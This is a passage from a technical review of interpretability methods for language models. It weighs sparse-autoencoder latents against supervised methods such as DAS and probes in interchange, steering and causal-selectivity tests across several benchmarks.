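- **Other amounts.** Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by 1, 2 and so on up to 9. Every version reached at least 96.6%, although a carry should only ever change the answer by 10.
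- **Removal.** Deleting the two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. The model might compensate for missing information, so the small drop isn't conclusive.
- **A map of the plane.** They moved hidden vectors to points all over the two-dimensional plane and recorded the resulting answers. Real sums with and without a carry both lay in a region where the answer didn't change. The direction that separated them was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer.

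For comparison, they mapped singular and plural subjects in Pythia-1B, which does use this distinction to choose verbs. Sentences with singular subjects already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and likewise for plural subjects and verbs.

Sutter and colleagues call the artificial variables *parasite features*. They also made one in Llama-3.1 that lets a review's topic, food or entertainment, control whether the model calls the review positive or negative. In new sentences, swapping the topic made the target label about 37 times more likely relative to the other label.

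If someone had entered this method in MIB, it would probably have scored highest in the carry column by a wide margin. The dictionaries would have looked worse by comparison, for failing to find a variable the model may not have. Sutter and colleagues caution, however, that the model could still represent a carry non-linearly.

### Where the models do seem to have the variable

The argument is much weaker for MIB's other variables. On new multiple-choice questions, DAS changed the position of the right answer with over 90% accuracy in both Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. Mueller and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the models work out the position before retrieving the letter. The models behave as if they have this variable, at least on these questions.

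In the best-layer scores, DAS leads the latents on answer position by 28 and 26 points in the two models. On the carry, it leads by 10 points in one model and trails by 9 in the other. If the choice of human variables caused the gap, DAS's lead should instead be largest where the model is least likely to have the variable.

City attributes are also hard to dismiss as human inventions, because the model is prompted for them directly. A model that answers "Japan" must have computed the country somewhere, though it could still lack a separate country variable, for instance if it retrieved each answer only after processing the question. But the mixture of factor analyzers described earlier learned its features without labels and matched DAS on continents in Gemma-2, so at least one of these human variables corresponds to structure that an unsupervised method can find.

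Generalising to new inputs doesn't prove that a variable is native, since parasite features also generalise. A useful check would be to map the subspace for answer position the way Sutter and colleagues mapped the carry. If the model uses the position variable that DAS found, its activations on questions whose answer is the second option should already lie in the region that makes it choose that option.

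### Whether dictionaries list the model's own variables

A benchmark that tests for human variables excuses a dictionary's low score only if the dictionary's latents are closer to the model's own variables than the human ones are. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on whether they are. A *canonical* set of features would be unique and complete, and none of its members would break down into simpler ones.

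Leask and colleagues inserted latents from large dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. They then trained a second sparse autoencoder on a dictionary's decoder directions and found that many latents broke down into simpler parts. A latent for Einstein, for example, became a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The latents in larger dictionaries therefore aren't basic units either. Dictionaries trained from different random seeds also differ, and there is no obvious way to tell which one contains the model's own variables.

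*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes another problem, *feature sharding*, in which two latents can have similar decoder directions but activate in different contexts. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, one latent activated on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In the sample examined, the latents activated 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Zhang and Wang then added each decoder direction to the hidden vector in 18 prompts where neither latent was active. Both directions usually raised the probability of the same word, and their overall effects on the output had a cosine similarity of 0.94.

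These latents could be one native variable that the dictionary has split by context. They could also be two native variables with similar effects, since a model may not have a single correct list of variables. In either case, a failure on a human variable can't be explained by saying that the dictionary found the model's own variables instead.

### Tests with known answers

When researchers fail to find a feature in a language model, it is hard to know why. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, lists these possible causes: the choice of hidden vectors, the dictionary's constraints, its training data and the encoding procedure. Researchers can compare a learned dictionary directly with the true one only on artificial data.

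Korznikov and colleagues made such a comparison using 100-dimensional vectors generated from 3,200 known features, with 20 active at a time. They gave the dictionaries the right size and sparsity. Three of the four dictionary designs explained 67 to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. Top-k autoencoders recovered nearly all of them in one version of the experiment.

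This is good evidence that dictionaries can miss the right variables even when people didn't choose those variables. The test may be harder for dictionaries than a real model is, though, because it has 32 features per dimension, whereas a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma-2 has about 7 latents per dimension.

A language model with known internal variables would provide a more realistic test. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to implement a known circuit for the sentences about Mary and John, but used it only to compare methods for finding important components. Researchers could use a model like this to test DAS and masked latents on two variables, one the model was built to use and a plausible one it doesn't use. A good method should find only the first. If DAS found both while the latents found only the first, the case against the benchmarks would be much stronger.

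One can also evaluate latents without choosing a variable in advance, as Zhang and Wang did for over 600 dictionaries. A language model wrote a description of each sampled latent, then used it to rank three new texts by how strongly they activated the latent. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six. The ranking was right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents with the largest average share of total activation, and 64.1% of the time for the rest.

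That difference is small, and the latents with the largest activations may not have the largest effects on the output. The test also favours latents that are easy to describe, so it again selects for human concepts. A more informative test would swap each latent's value between inputs, measure how much the model's output changes, and check whether separately trained dictionaries agree on which latents matter most. Latents that had large effects and appeared consistently across dictionaries would be better candidates for native variables, and researchers could then test whether DAS still has an advantage on them.

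## How much labels recover when they only choose dictionary features

A masked dictionary can fail an interchange test because no set of its latents carries the variable, or because training picks the wrong latents. Better selection would fix only the second problem. It helps a lot in steering, where researchers increase a latent's value instead of swapping it. Carefully chosen latents score about three times as high in steering as those in the best-known benchmark, though part of that gain comes from easier concepts and a different judge. In interchange tests, the mask already chooses latents by their effect on the output, so better selection would help less, and most of the gap with DAS remains.

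### Splitting the gap in MIB

Masked neurons are a useful intermediate comparison between masked latents and DAS because they use the same labels and the same kind of mask as the latents, but no dictionary. For answer position in Gemma-2, the layer averages are 51% for latents, 63% for neurons and 77% for DAS. Replacing latents with neurons recovers 12 of the 26 points between latents and DAS, and the learned rotation accounts for the other 14. For continent, neurons recover 2 of the 11 points and the rotation accounts for the other 9.

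The table gives this split, in percentage points, for Mueller and colleagues' results. "Dictionary" is the neurons' lead over the latents, and "rotation" is DAS's lead over the neurons.

| Variable | Model | Layer average: dictionary, rotation | Best layer: dictionary, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, simple questions | Gemma-2 | 12, 14 | 19, 9 |
| Answer position, simple questions | Llama-3.1 | 8, 11 | 8, 18 |
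| Answer position, science questions | Gemma-2 | 9, 13 | 10, 8 |
| Answer position, science questions | Llama-3.1 | 14, 5 | 15, 2 |
| Continent | Gemma-2 | 2, 9 | −1, 14 |
| Continent | Llama-3.1 | 4, 7 | 8, 3 |
| Country | Gemma-2 | 4, 4 | 9, 2 |
| Country | Llama-3.1 | 3, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Language | Gemma-2 | 1, 8 | −1, 12 |
| Language | Llama-3.1 | 3, 5 | 7, 6 |

On answer position, using the dictionary lowers the score by at least 8 points in every row. On city attributes, it lowers the layer averages only slightly, and most of DAS's lead in those averages comes from the rotation.

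On the simple questions, masked latents did worse than copying the whole vector, possibly because about 300 training pairs, which allow only about 40 updates at the batch sizes used, are too few to find a good mask. The science questions (the easy part of ARC) supply about 9,000 pairs, for roughly 375 updates in Gemma-2 and 560 in Llama-3.1, yet the latents still trail the neurons by 9 and 14 points. At their best layer, the latents reach 70% and 67%, a little below the 74% and 72% for the whole vector. So a shortage of training data probably isn't the main reason the latents do badly on answer position. Information lost in the reconstruction error remains a good candidate.

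The layer averages don't show where each method works. DAS can find the position at many layers, which raises its average even if another method does nearly as well at one of them. When each method is scored at its own best layer, the split for simple questions in Gemma-2 becomes 19 and 9, so most of the gap is now between latents and neurons. For continent it becomes −1 and 14. But these figures are differences between scores from different layers, and taking the best of many layers favours lucky results, especially with 50 test questions. Comparing all three methods at each layer would be more informative than either summary.

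The averages also combine easy and hard pairs. For answer position, the source question can differ from the base in the position of the right answer, in the option letters, or in both. If only the letters differ, the answer shouldn't change, so a swap with no effect is correct. Since each kind of pair counts equally, doing nothing scores about a third. For continent, doing nothing scores at least 50%, because half of the prompts ask about another attribute. The latents' 64% is therefore at most 14 points above doing nothing, and DAS's 75% is at most 25 points above.

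This split doesn't distinguish between features missing from the dictionary and features the mask chose badly. A mask over latents has about seven times as many settings to learn as a mask over Gemma-2's neurons, so some of the loss from using the dictionary could come from poor selection. The part of the gap due to rotation is easier to interpret. Any set of neurons spans a subspace that DAS could in principle learn, so when DAS does better, it has usually found directions that no choice of neurons provides.

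### How steering differs from swapping

Steering tests whether a direction can make a model write about a concept. In the simplest version, the researcher adds a multiple of a latent's decoder direction w to the hidden vector at every token:

h′ = h + αw

The strength α is the researcher's choice. An interchange intervention instead copies the latent's value from a real input, which could be zero.

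Steering is easier in one respect because it doesn't use the encoder. In the earlier example of absorption, swapping the Europe and Asia latents changed nothing because they didn't activate on Paris or Tokyo. Steering can still add the Asia direction and subtract the Europe direction. The dictionary also doesn't have to reconstruct the hidden vector well, as long as one of its directions has the right effect.

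The two tests also define success differently. Steering succeeds if the text mentions the concept, reads well and follows the user's instruction, even if related attributes change. A direction that carried both "Asia" and "Japan" could steer well towards Asia but fail to change the continent without also changing the country. A good steering score is therefore weak evidence that a latent would pass an interchange test.

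### Latents chosen by their descriptions

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering methods at two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 2B and 9B models. They used dictionaries from Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope collection. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes language models' descriptions of the latents.

Each concept was the description of a particular latent, and the standard dictionary method steered with that latent. The supervised methods learned from 144 examples per concept. Half were responses that a language model wrote to include the concept, and half were ordinary responses from the model under study.

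Every method then steered the model's responses to ten instructions per concept, at 14 strengths. Five instructions determined the best strength for that concept, and the other five supplied the score. A language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, the instruction and fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero.

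| Method | What the labelled examples do | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average of all four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Nothing | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Train small additions to the model's weights | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Train one direction to detect and produce the concept | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference in averages | Define one direction | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
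| Latent with the matching description | Nothing | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| Latent that best detects the concept | Choose one latent | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Train one direction to detect the concept | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |

Using labels to choose the latent made almost no difference to steering. Wu and colleagues tried this in case the Neuronpedia descriptions were poor, searching the dictionary for the latent that best separated examples with each concept from examples without it. Detection improved greatly. The chance that a latent ranked a random positive example above a random negative one rose from about 70% to 92%, averaged over concepts. But the average steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

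Learning a direction from labels doesn't guarantee good steering either. The linear probe scored lower than the latents, and so did a vector trained only to make the positive responses more likely, which averaged 0.026. ReFT-r1, which combines detection with training on the model's output, scored more than three times as high as the latents. All of these methods steer by adding a single direction, so that limit alone doesn't explain the dictionaries' low scores.

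Wu and colleagues accept that the descriptions are partly to blame. These descriptions are often about particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. A latent with a wrong description can get a low steering score even when it has a strong and consistent effect on something else.

### Latents chosen by their effects

Perhaps detection is simply the wrong basis for choosing a latent. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, proposed choosing latents by what they do to the output instead. Their *output score* takes three steps:

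1. Multiply the latent's decoder direction by the model's output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens.
2. Give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and push the latent up strongly.
3. Find the highest-ranked of those 20 tokens in the model's new output, and multiply its probability p by 1 − r/V, where r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary. Subtract the same quantity for the unsteered model.

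The score is high when increasing the latent's activation makes the model produce the tokens that the latent's direction appears to promote. Computing it takes one run of the model per latent and no labelled examples, so any improvement comes from measuring effects, not from additional labels.

In Gemma-2 2B, for example, a latent in layer 8 responds strongly to the word "primary" but has an output score near zero. Steering with it has no effect at low strength, and at high strength makes the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 promotes tokens for "hair" and has an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength makes the model write about a girl whose hair is a mess.

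Arad and colleagues applied the score to the concepts and latents from AxBench, leaving out latents below a threshold.

| Latents kept | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as scored in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, as rescored | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

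The reported two- to threefold improvement, which is said to make latents competitive with supervised methods, overstates the filter's effect because scores had already risen before any latents were removed. The filter accounts for about 25% of the total rise at layer 31 (0.083 of 0.330) and about 70% at layer 20.

The rest of the rise comes from differences in the experiment. Arad and colleagues used a different language model as the judge and sampled different instructions. They chose the strength by dividing the number of expected tokens by a measure of how unnatural the text was, whereas Wu and colleagues used the judge's ratings. The scores for LoRA and ReFT-r1 come from the original benchmark, so a different judge rated them. If the new judge is more lenient, it would give those methods higher scores too.

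The filter also drops a concept along with its latent instead of finding a better latent for that concept. Suppose two of ten latents score 1.0 and the other eight score 0.1. The average is 0.28, and a perfect filter raises it to 1.0, but a researcher interested in one of the other eight concepts is no better off. In a random sample of latents from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%. So the result is good evidence that researchers can predict which latents will steer well, but much weaker evidence about whether a dictionary has a good latent for a concept chosen in advance.

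Using several latents could help when a concept is split across them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour gives worse steering than other choices from the same dictionary. Latents close to the direction of a linear probe often steered about as well as the top-ranked ones, which suggests adding them to capture parts of the concept that the ranking missed.

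### Labels from Stack Exchange

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) make the best case so far that labels can find good steering latents. They replaced the Neuronpedia descriptions with tags that users had added to posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. A post about baseball, for example, might have the tags "baseball" and "mlb".

For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted that the post had a given tag if the share exceeded a threshold. They rated each pairing of a latent and a tag by

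2TP / (2TP + c·FP + FN)

at the best threshold. TP counts the posts where the latent correctly predicted the tag, FP those where it predicted the tag wrongly, and FN those where it missed the tag. The weight c adjusts for how common the tag is. With their settings, c is about 10 for a tag on 1% of posts, so one false alarm costs as much as ten misses. The reason for this choice is that users often leave out tags for minor topics. A latent that was active on a few words in a post may therefore be right even when the tag is missing, and a heavy penalty favours high thresholds that ignore such brief mentions.

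They then discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs per forum. For each pair, they steered Gemma-2 9B's responses to 20 instructions, holding the latent at each of 20 strengths. They used cross-validation to choose the strength and estimate the score.

Latents from several forums scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting. When a model steered with an "alcohol" latent was asked how to say "good evening" in French, it answered correctly and then warned against excessive drinking. This response scored 1.5.

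However, the concepts differ from those in the original benchmark. Tags are short and familiar, while Neuronpedia descriptions include phrases such as "technical terms and parameters related to errors and status in programming contexts". Prompting also scored higher on the tags, so they seem to be easier. Jørgensen and Hansen didn't rerun LoRA on the tags, where it would probably have scored higher too. "On par with LoRA" therefore refers to LoRA's score on the original, apparently harder concepts.

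Easier concepts don't fully explain the improvement. On the concept rating alone, the latents scored nearly as well as prompting on the tags, but not on the Neuronpedia descriptions. If the tags had only made the task easier for every method, the gap between the latents and prompting would not necessarily have narrowed. The selected latents also steered better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia descriptions, even without the filter on output scores. So the procedure finds better latents as well as better names for them.

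Tuning explains little of the gain. Jørgensen and Hansen write that the original benchmark used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing a separate strength for each concept. The new experiment used more instructions to choose each strength, which should make the choice less noisy. But when Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia descriptions, the scores were close to the original ones. They also held latents at a fixed value, which Wu and colleagues had found to work worse on average than adding a direction.

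Choosing a separate strength for each latent still makes sense, because the strength needed to produce an effect varies widely. In one 9-billion-parameter model, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that 2.7% of the tested latents in layer 20 didn't respond at any strength tried, compared with 46% in layer 36.

Like the output score, this procedure chooses concepts as well as latents, because it keeps the 50 pairs that match best and drops every tag without a good latent. It also failed to steer Llama-3.1 8B well with that model's public dictionaries, so its success may depend on Gemma Scope.

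### How far selection closes the gap

In steering, better selection closes much of the gap with LoRA for concepts that have a suitable latent. The selected latents score 0.47 to 0.55, and perhaps 0.6 on Stack Exchange tags, compared with 0.58 to 0.60 for LoRA and above 1 for prompting. The size of the improvement is unknown for concepts chosen in advance. Measuring it would require running LoRA and ReFT-r1 on the Stack Exchange tags with the same judge, and giving the dictionary a zero for each tag without a matching latent.

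Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, comes closer to MIB's split by using the same examples both to choose a latent and to build a direction. The examples were prompts with and without an instruction, such as answering in lowercase. Xie chose latents that were among the most active only when the instruction was present, and compared them with the average difference between the hidden vectors for the two kinds of prompt. For lowercase, steering with two of the latents worked 91% and 92% of the time, against 96% for the average difference. Neither latent's description had any obvious connection to lowercase, so choosing by description would have missed both. For JSON, a data format, the best latent worked 44% of the time, against 98% for the average difference. On mathematical reasoning, the chosen latents did better than the average difference.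 The loss from only choosing latents therefore depends heavily on the concept.

Interchange tests have no similar mistake to correct, because the mask already selects latents by their effect and can combine any number of them. Changing the features helps much more. With the same kind of mask, the mixture of factor analyzers matched DAS on the continent variable in Gemma-2, while the SAE latents fell well short. For that variable, at least, the SAE seems to lack features that another unsupervised method provides.

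Another experiment suggests that training the dictionary contributes surprisingly little. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries with decoder directions fixed at random values, and these still scored 0.57 to 0.62 on RAVEL. Dictionaries whose directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points reached 0.78, matching or beating fully trained ones. Chanin's scrambled dictionary scored only 0.29, but its encoder had trained with different directions, whereas Korznikov's encoders had trained with their random ones. If selecting features with labels works almost as well when the directions are nearly random, a respectable RAVEL score mostly reflects the mask and the size of the dictionary.

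One could test selection by adding the DAS directions to a dictionary as extra latents. Each direction r would need two latents, one for positive values and one for negative values. Swapping both adds r times the difference between the source and base values along r, which is what DAS does. A perfect mask would then score at least as well as DAS. If a trained mask selected the new latents and matched DAS, the original dictionary must have lacked the right features. If it fell short, poor selection would be part of the problem.

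## Whether a feature that detects a concept also controls it

A latent can track a concept closely and still be a poor tool for changing it. In one careful study, most latents responded to only one concept, yet increasing a latent also changed unrelated concepts. If that result holds, part of the dictionaries' failure must come from what later layers do with a latent's direction, and not only from missing information.

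### Four concepts in generated sentences

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Each sentence has a voice (active or passive), a tense (present or past), a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a domain (news, science, fantasy or other). "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", for example, is active, present, positive and about science. Because every sentence has all four labels, one can check what a latent for one concept does to the other three. (Aaron Mueller was also first author of MIB.)

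They trained several types of dictionary on the hidden vectors of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, including standard ReLU and top-k designs and one trained on differences between vectors. They also tested public dictionaries trained on ordinary text. To test whether dictionaries fail to separate concepts that often occur together, they varied the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain in the training sentences from 0 to 1.

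The supervised method in the comparison was a linear probe for each concept value, not DAS, so its training did not change the hidden vector or use the model's output.

### What the latents detect

The first test selected the latent whose activation correlated best with each concept value, then averaged these correlations on the test sentences. Probes generally did much better than the dictionaries until the correlation between the two concepts reached about 0.9. The public dictionaries did about as well as the best of those trained on the generated sentences. So training a dictionary on the task's own text, which MIB didn't do, made little difference, at least for detecting these simple concepts.

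Four further measures show where the dictionaries fell short. Each is based on classifiers that predict the concepts from the latents:

- **Disentanglement** is high when each latent helps to predict only one concept. A latent that is equally useful for all of them scores 0.
- **Completeness** is high when a single latent is enough to predict a concept, and low when many latents share the work.
- **Informativeness** is the accuracy with which a classifier can predict the concepts from all the latents together.
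- **Explicitness** is high when a very simple classifier does this as well as a complex one.

The dictionaries scored high on every measure except completeness. Mueller and colleagues then limited the classifiers to a fixed number of latents and found that accuracy levelled off at about ten latents per concept. With the ReLU dictionaries, accuracy was still rising at 50 latents.

So the dictionaries kept the information about these four concepts but spread each concept over several latents, as expected from the splitting argument. This is evidence that lost information doesn't generally explain the gap, though a dictionary could still lose subtler information, such as the position of a multiple-choice answer.

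The high disentanglement score is less reliable. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested such measures on artificial representations with known contents and found that when there are more latents than concepts, disentanglement can look high even though the latents mix concepts. Every sparse dictionary in the multi-concept study, which shares three authors with that paper, has far more latents than the grammar has concepts.

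### What increasing a latent changes

For the causal test, Mueller and colleagues took the best-correlated latent for each concept value and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. They kept the reconstruction error, so the hidden vector changed only along the latent's direction. They then used a probe on the model's final layer to measure how much the log odds of every concept value changed.

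Selectivity compares a latent's effect on its own concept with its effects on all the others:

selectivity = |change in its own concept value| / Σ |change in each value of the other concepts|

Independence makes the same comparison for a concept, dividing the effect of the concept's own latent by the summed effects of the latents for other concepts. Both scores can exceed 1 because their denominators leave out the intended effect.

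The table gives the averages for the two standard designs. In each cell, the first figure is for a correlation of 0.1 between positive sentiment and science, and the second is for 0.9.

| Dictionary | Model | Independence | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Pythia-70M | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.29, 0.31 |
| ReLU | Gemma-2-2B | 0.24, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.29 |
| Top-k | Pythia-70M | 0.60, 0.49 | 0.84, 0.53 |
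| Top-k | Gemma-2-2B | 0.43, 0.76 | 0.45, 0.67 |

Mueller and colleagues had expected high scores because the latents looked well separated in the first tests. They conclude that a latent's correlations with concepts don't predict how selectively it steers.

The scores understate how selective the latents are, because they divide the intended effect by the sum of many side effects. The grammar has 11 concept values, and a latent for positive sentiment can disturb eight unrelated ones. If it moves its own value by 3 and each of the eight by 1, its selectivity is 3/8, or about 0.38. By the same arithmetic, the top-k score of 0.45 in Gemma-2 means that the intended effect was between three and four times the average side effect. Latents mainly control their own concept, but their side effects add up to more than the intended effect.

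Correlated training data doesn't seem to be the cause, since overall scores are no lower at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0.1. But only one pair of values was correlated, so an average over all the concepts could hide a change in that pair. Choosing latents by their estimated effect on the output, which helped a lot in steering, didn't solve the problem either. It made the effects larger but slightly less selective.

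Three features of the experiment limit what it says about the gap with DAS:

- An interchange intervention never sets a latent to five times its maximum, and side effects might be smaller at ordinary values.
- The ReLU dictionaries were hardly sparse, with 41 to 50% of their latents active at a time. The top-k dictionaries are closer to those in MIB, and they were more selective.
- The reported selectivity scores cover only dictionaries, so there is no supervised score to compare them with.

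The missing comparison matters most because supervision alone doesn't guarantee that an intervention changes only the target attribute. On RAVEL, ordinary DAS often changed other attributes, and only the multi-task version mostly avoided this.

### Why additive effects can still be unselective

Mueller and colleagues tested whether the side effects could come from latents interfering with one another. They increased two latents separately, added up their effects on a concept, and compared the sum with the effect of increasing both at once. The sums matched the actual effects almost exactly, explaining 98% to 100% of their variation (R² between 0.98 and 1.00) for every dictionary tested.

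That result can occur even when side effects are large. Suppose increasing latent A raises the log odds of both positive sentiment and past tense by 2, while increasing latent B raises them by 1 and 3, respectively.

| Change | Positive sentiment | Past tense |
|---|---|---|
| Increase A | +2 | +2 |
| Increase B | +1 | +3 |
| Increase both | +3 | +5 |

The effects add perfectly, but neither latent controls only one concept. If the later layers respond roughly linearly, adding a direction w to the hidden vector changes the log odds of a concept by g·w, where g is that concept's gradient. Adding two directions changes them by g·(w₁ + w₂) = g·w₁ + g·w₂, so the effects add whatever the directions are. A direction is selective only if g·w is zero for every concept except the intended one. In a linear model, even two latents with identical decoder directions would have additive effects, although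 Mueller and colleagues call additive latents *disjoint* and take this to mean that they act on separate subspaces.

Additivity also suggests how a supervised method could avoid the side effects. In the example, adding three units of A and subtracting two units of B raises sentiment by 4 and leaves tense unchanged. DAS can learn a direction like this if the direction also carries the variable. A learned mask can't set these proportions, because it only selects whether to swap A, B or both, and the two inputs determine how much each one changes. A dictionary could therefore contain all the information needed for a selective intervention, and a mask over its features could still fail to produce one.

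This depends on the effects staying additive, and they may not in generated text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, suppressed three latents in Qwen3-1.7B that they had labelled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder". Suppressing any one left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength turned them into sentence frames filled with placeholder words. The combined change was about 60% as long as the average hidden vector, so it may have pushed the model beyond the range where a linear approximation holds. However, random changes that distorted the hidden vectors by the same amount rarely produced the placeholder text.

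### Reading a concept and writing it

The probes' success at detection doesn't show that they would also be better at control. Suppose a model stores a review's sentiment c and its topic t, each +1 or −1, in two neurons:

neuron 1 = c + t

neuron 2 = t

The best way to read the sentiment c is to subtract neuron 2 from neuron 1, which gives c exactly. But adding the matching direction, (1, −1), to the hidden vector raises neuron 1 by 1 and lowers neuron 2 by 1, which raises c by 2 and also lowers t by 1. Changing the sentiment alone requires changing only neuron 1, the neuron whose average value differs between positive and negative reviews.

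*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found that the best direction for detecting a concept generally differed from the best direction for steering in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The study compared a series of directions, ranging from a probe-like direction, adjusted for how the hidden vectors vary within each class, to the plain difference between the class averages. It compared them at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, covering truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the difference in averages than the best detection direction was. The study computed its directions from a formula, so the result may not apply exactly to probes trained in the usual way.

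A supervised direction can detect a concept perfectly and still steer the model the wrong way. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre et al., 2026) tested Gemma-2-2B-it with questions about real and invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The difference in average hidden vectors separated the two perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. One dictionary latent was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it up to 50 times didn't change the refusals. This latent was in layer 22 of 26, so the model may already have computed its answer by then. Whether a name is recognised as unknown is also a different variable from whether the model refuses.

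The difference between reading and writing doesn't by itself explain why DAS beats dictionaries, because a dictionary can read and write along different directions and DAS can't. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that a dictionary detects with its encoder and generates with its decoder. In the example, the encoder can read neuron 1 − neuron 2 while the decoder writes only to neuron 1, so swapping that latent changes the sentiment and leaves the topic alone. With k = 1, DAS has to use the probe's direction to read the sentiment without the topic, and because it also writes along that direction, the swap shifts t by half as much as it changes c. The advantage of DAS must lie in how it chooses its directions, which it tests on the model during training.

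### Latents that match a feature but never activate

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026) claims that a latent can match a known feature almost perfectly and still have no causal effect. Bal trained a toy network to compress 32 known features into eight dimensions. The network represented 22 of them well and dropped the rest. Bal then trained two top-k dictionaries of 128 latents on the network's hidden vectors, a good one with four latents active at a time and a poor one with 13. For each of the 22 features, Bal took the latent whose decoder direction was closest to the feature's and called it *causally inert* if it never activated when the feature was present.

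The abstract reports that up to 77% of the features passing a standard test of recovery (a cosine similarity of at least 0.90) were inert in the poor dictionary. The experiment doesn't support that figure. The 77% is 17 of all 22 features, and Bal identifies only one of those 17 as having passed the test. In a rerun with stricter control of numerical errors, 18 features passed in the poor dictionary, and three of them were inert. In the good dictionary, all 22 passed and two were inert, as in the first run. Bal attributes the changes to the rerun converging to different weights, but they are large. In the earlier experiments, the poor configuration recovered only about 11% of the features.

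The inert matches in the rerun occur because the toy network stores some features in pairs that point in opposite directions, and the audit matches features to latents without regard to sign. A latent pointing along feature 1 therefore also counts as a near-perfect match for feature 8, which points the other way. Since activations can't be negative, the latent responds to feature 1 and never to feature 8, so the audit matched feature 8 to the wrong latent. Another of the 128 latents might point the right way and fit only slightly less closely.

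These latents can still affect the output. Adding the direction with its sign reversed raised the output for the intended feature 143 to 310 times as much as it changed the others on average. As with the absorbed "Europe" latent, the decoder direction alone isn't enough to predict the result of an interchange intervention.

There is little evidence about how often this happens in language models. Bal checked 83 concepts in a public dictionary for GPT-2 small, using a looser threshold of 0.5. Only seven had a matching latent, and one of those latents was inert.

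### The effects of latents chosen for RAVEL

The studies so far mostly increased or suppressed latents chosen for what they detect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) instead examined latents that a learned mask had selected for changing a city's country. They used three dictionaries of about 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B, removed one latent at a time in many prompts, and recorded how the score of every possible next token changed.

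The masks had selected between 2,828 and 12,900 latents. Of these, 40 to 59% had a measurable effect in fewer than eight prompts. Among the remaining 10,632, only 25 changed the output in one consistent direction, while 14 to 36%, depending on the dictionary, had effects that mostly varied along a few directions. The method found no simple pattern for most of the others.

This fits the idea that a latent's effect depends heavily on what later layers do with it, but an inconsistent effect isn't necessarily a fault. A good country latent should influence the answer when the prompt asks for a country and have no effect when it asks for a continent. Its effect should also vary with which other countries are plausible answers. Hoang and colleagues didn't measure a DAS subspace in the same way. If removing the part of the hidden vector in that subspace had equally varied effects, consistency would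 explain little of the gap between DAS and the dictionaries. If the effects were much more consistent for DAS, that would be good evidence that the directions in these dictionaries are poorly matched to the computations in later layers.

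## Whether training dictionaries on downstream effects narrows the gap

Training dictionaries to preserve the model's output has not yet improved their interchange scores, though it should if squared error is the wrong objective. On GPT-2 small, dictionaries trained this way scored well below masked neurons, and on Gemma-2-2B they scored lower on RAVEL than dictionaries trained on squared error alone. This training favours small components that affect the output, but it only tests the sum of all the latents, whereas an interchange intervention depends on what one group of latents does separately from the rest.

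### End-to-end training

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replace the hidden vector with its reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and compare the resulting probabilities ŷ with the model's original probabilities y. The dictionary then minimises

KL(ŷ, y) + φ||f||₁

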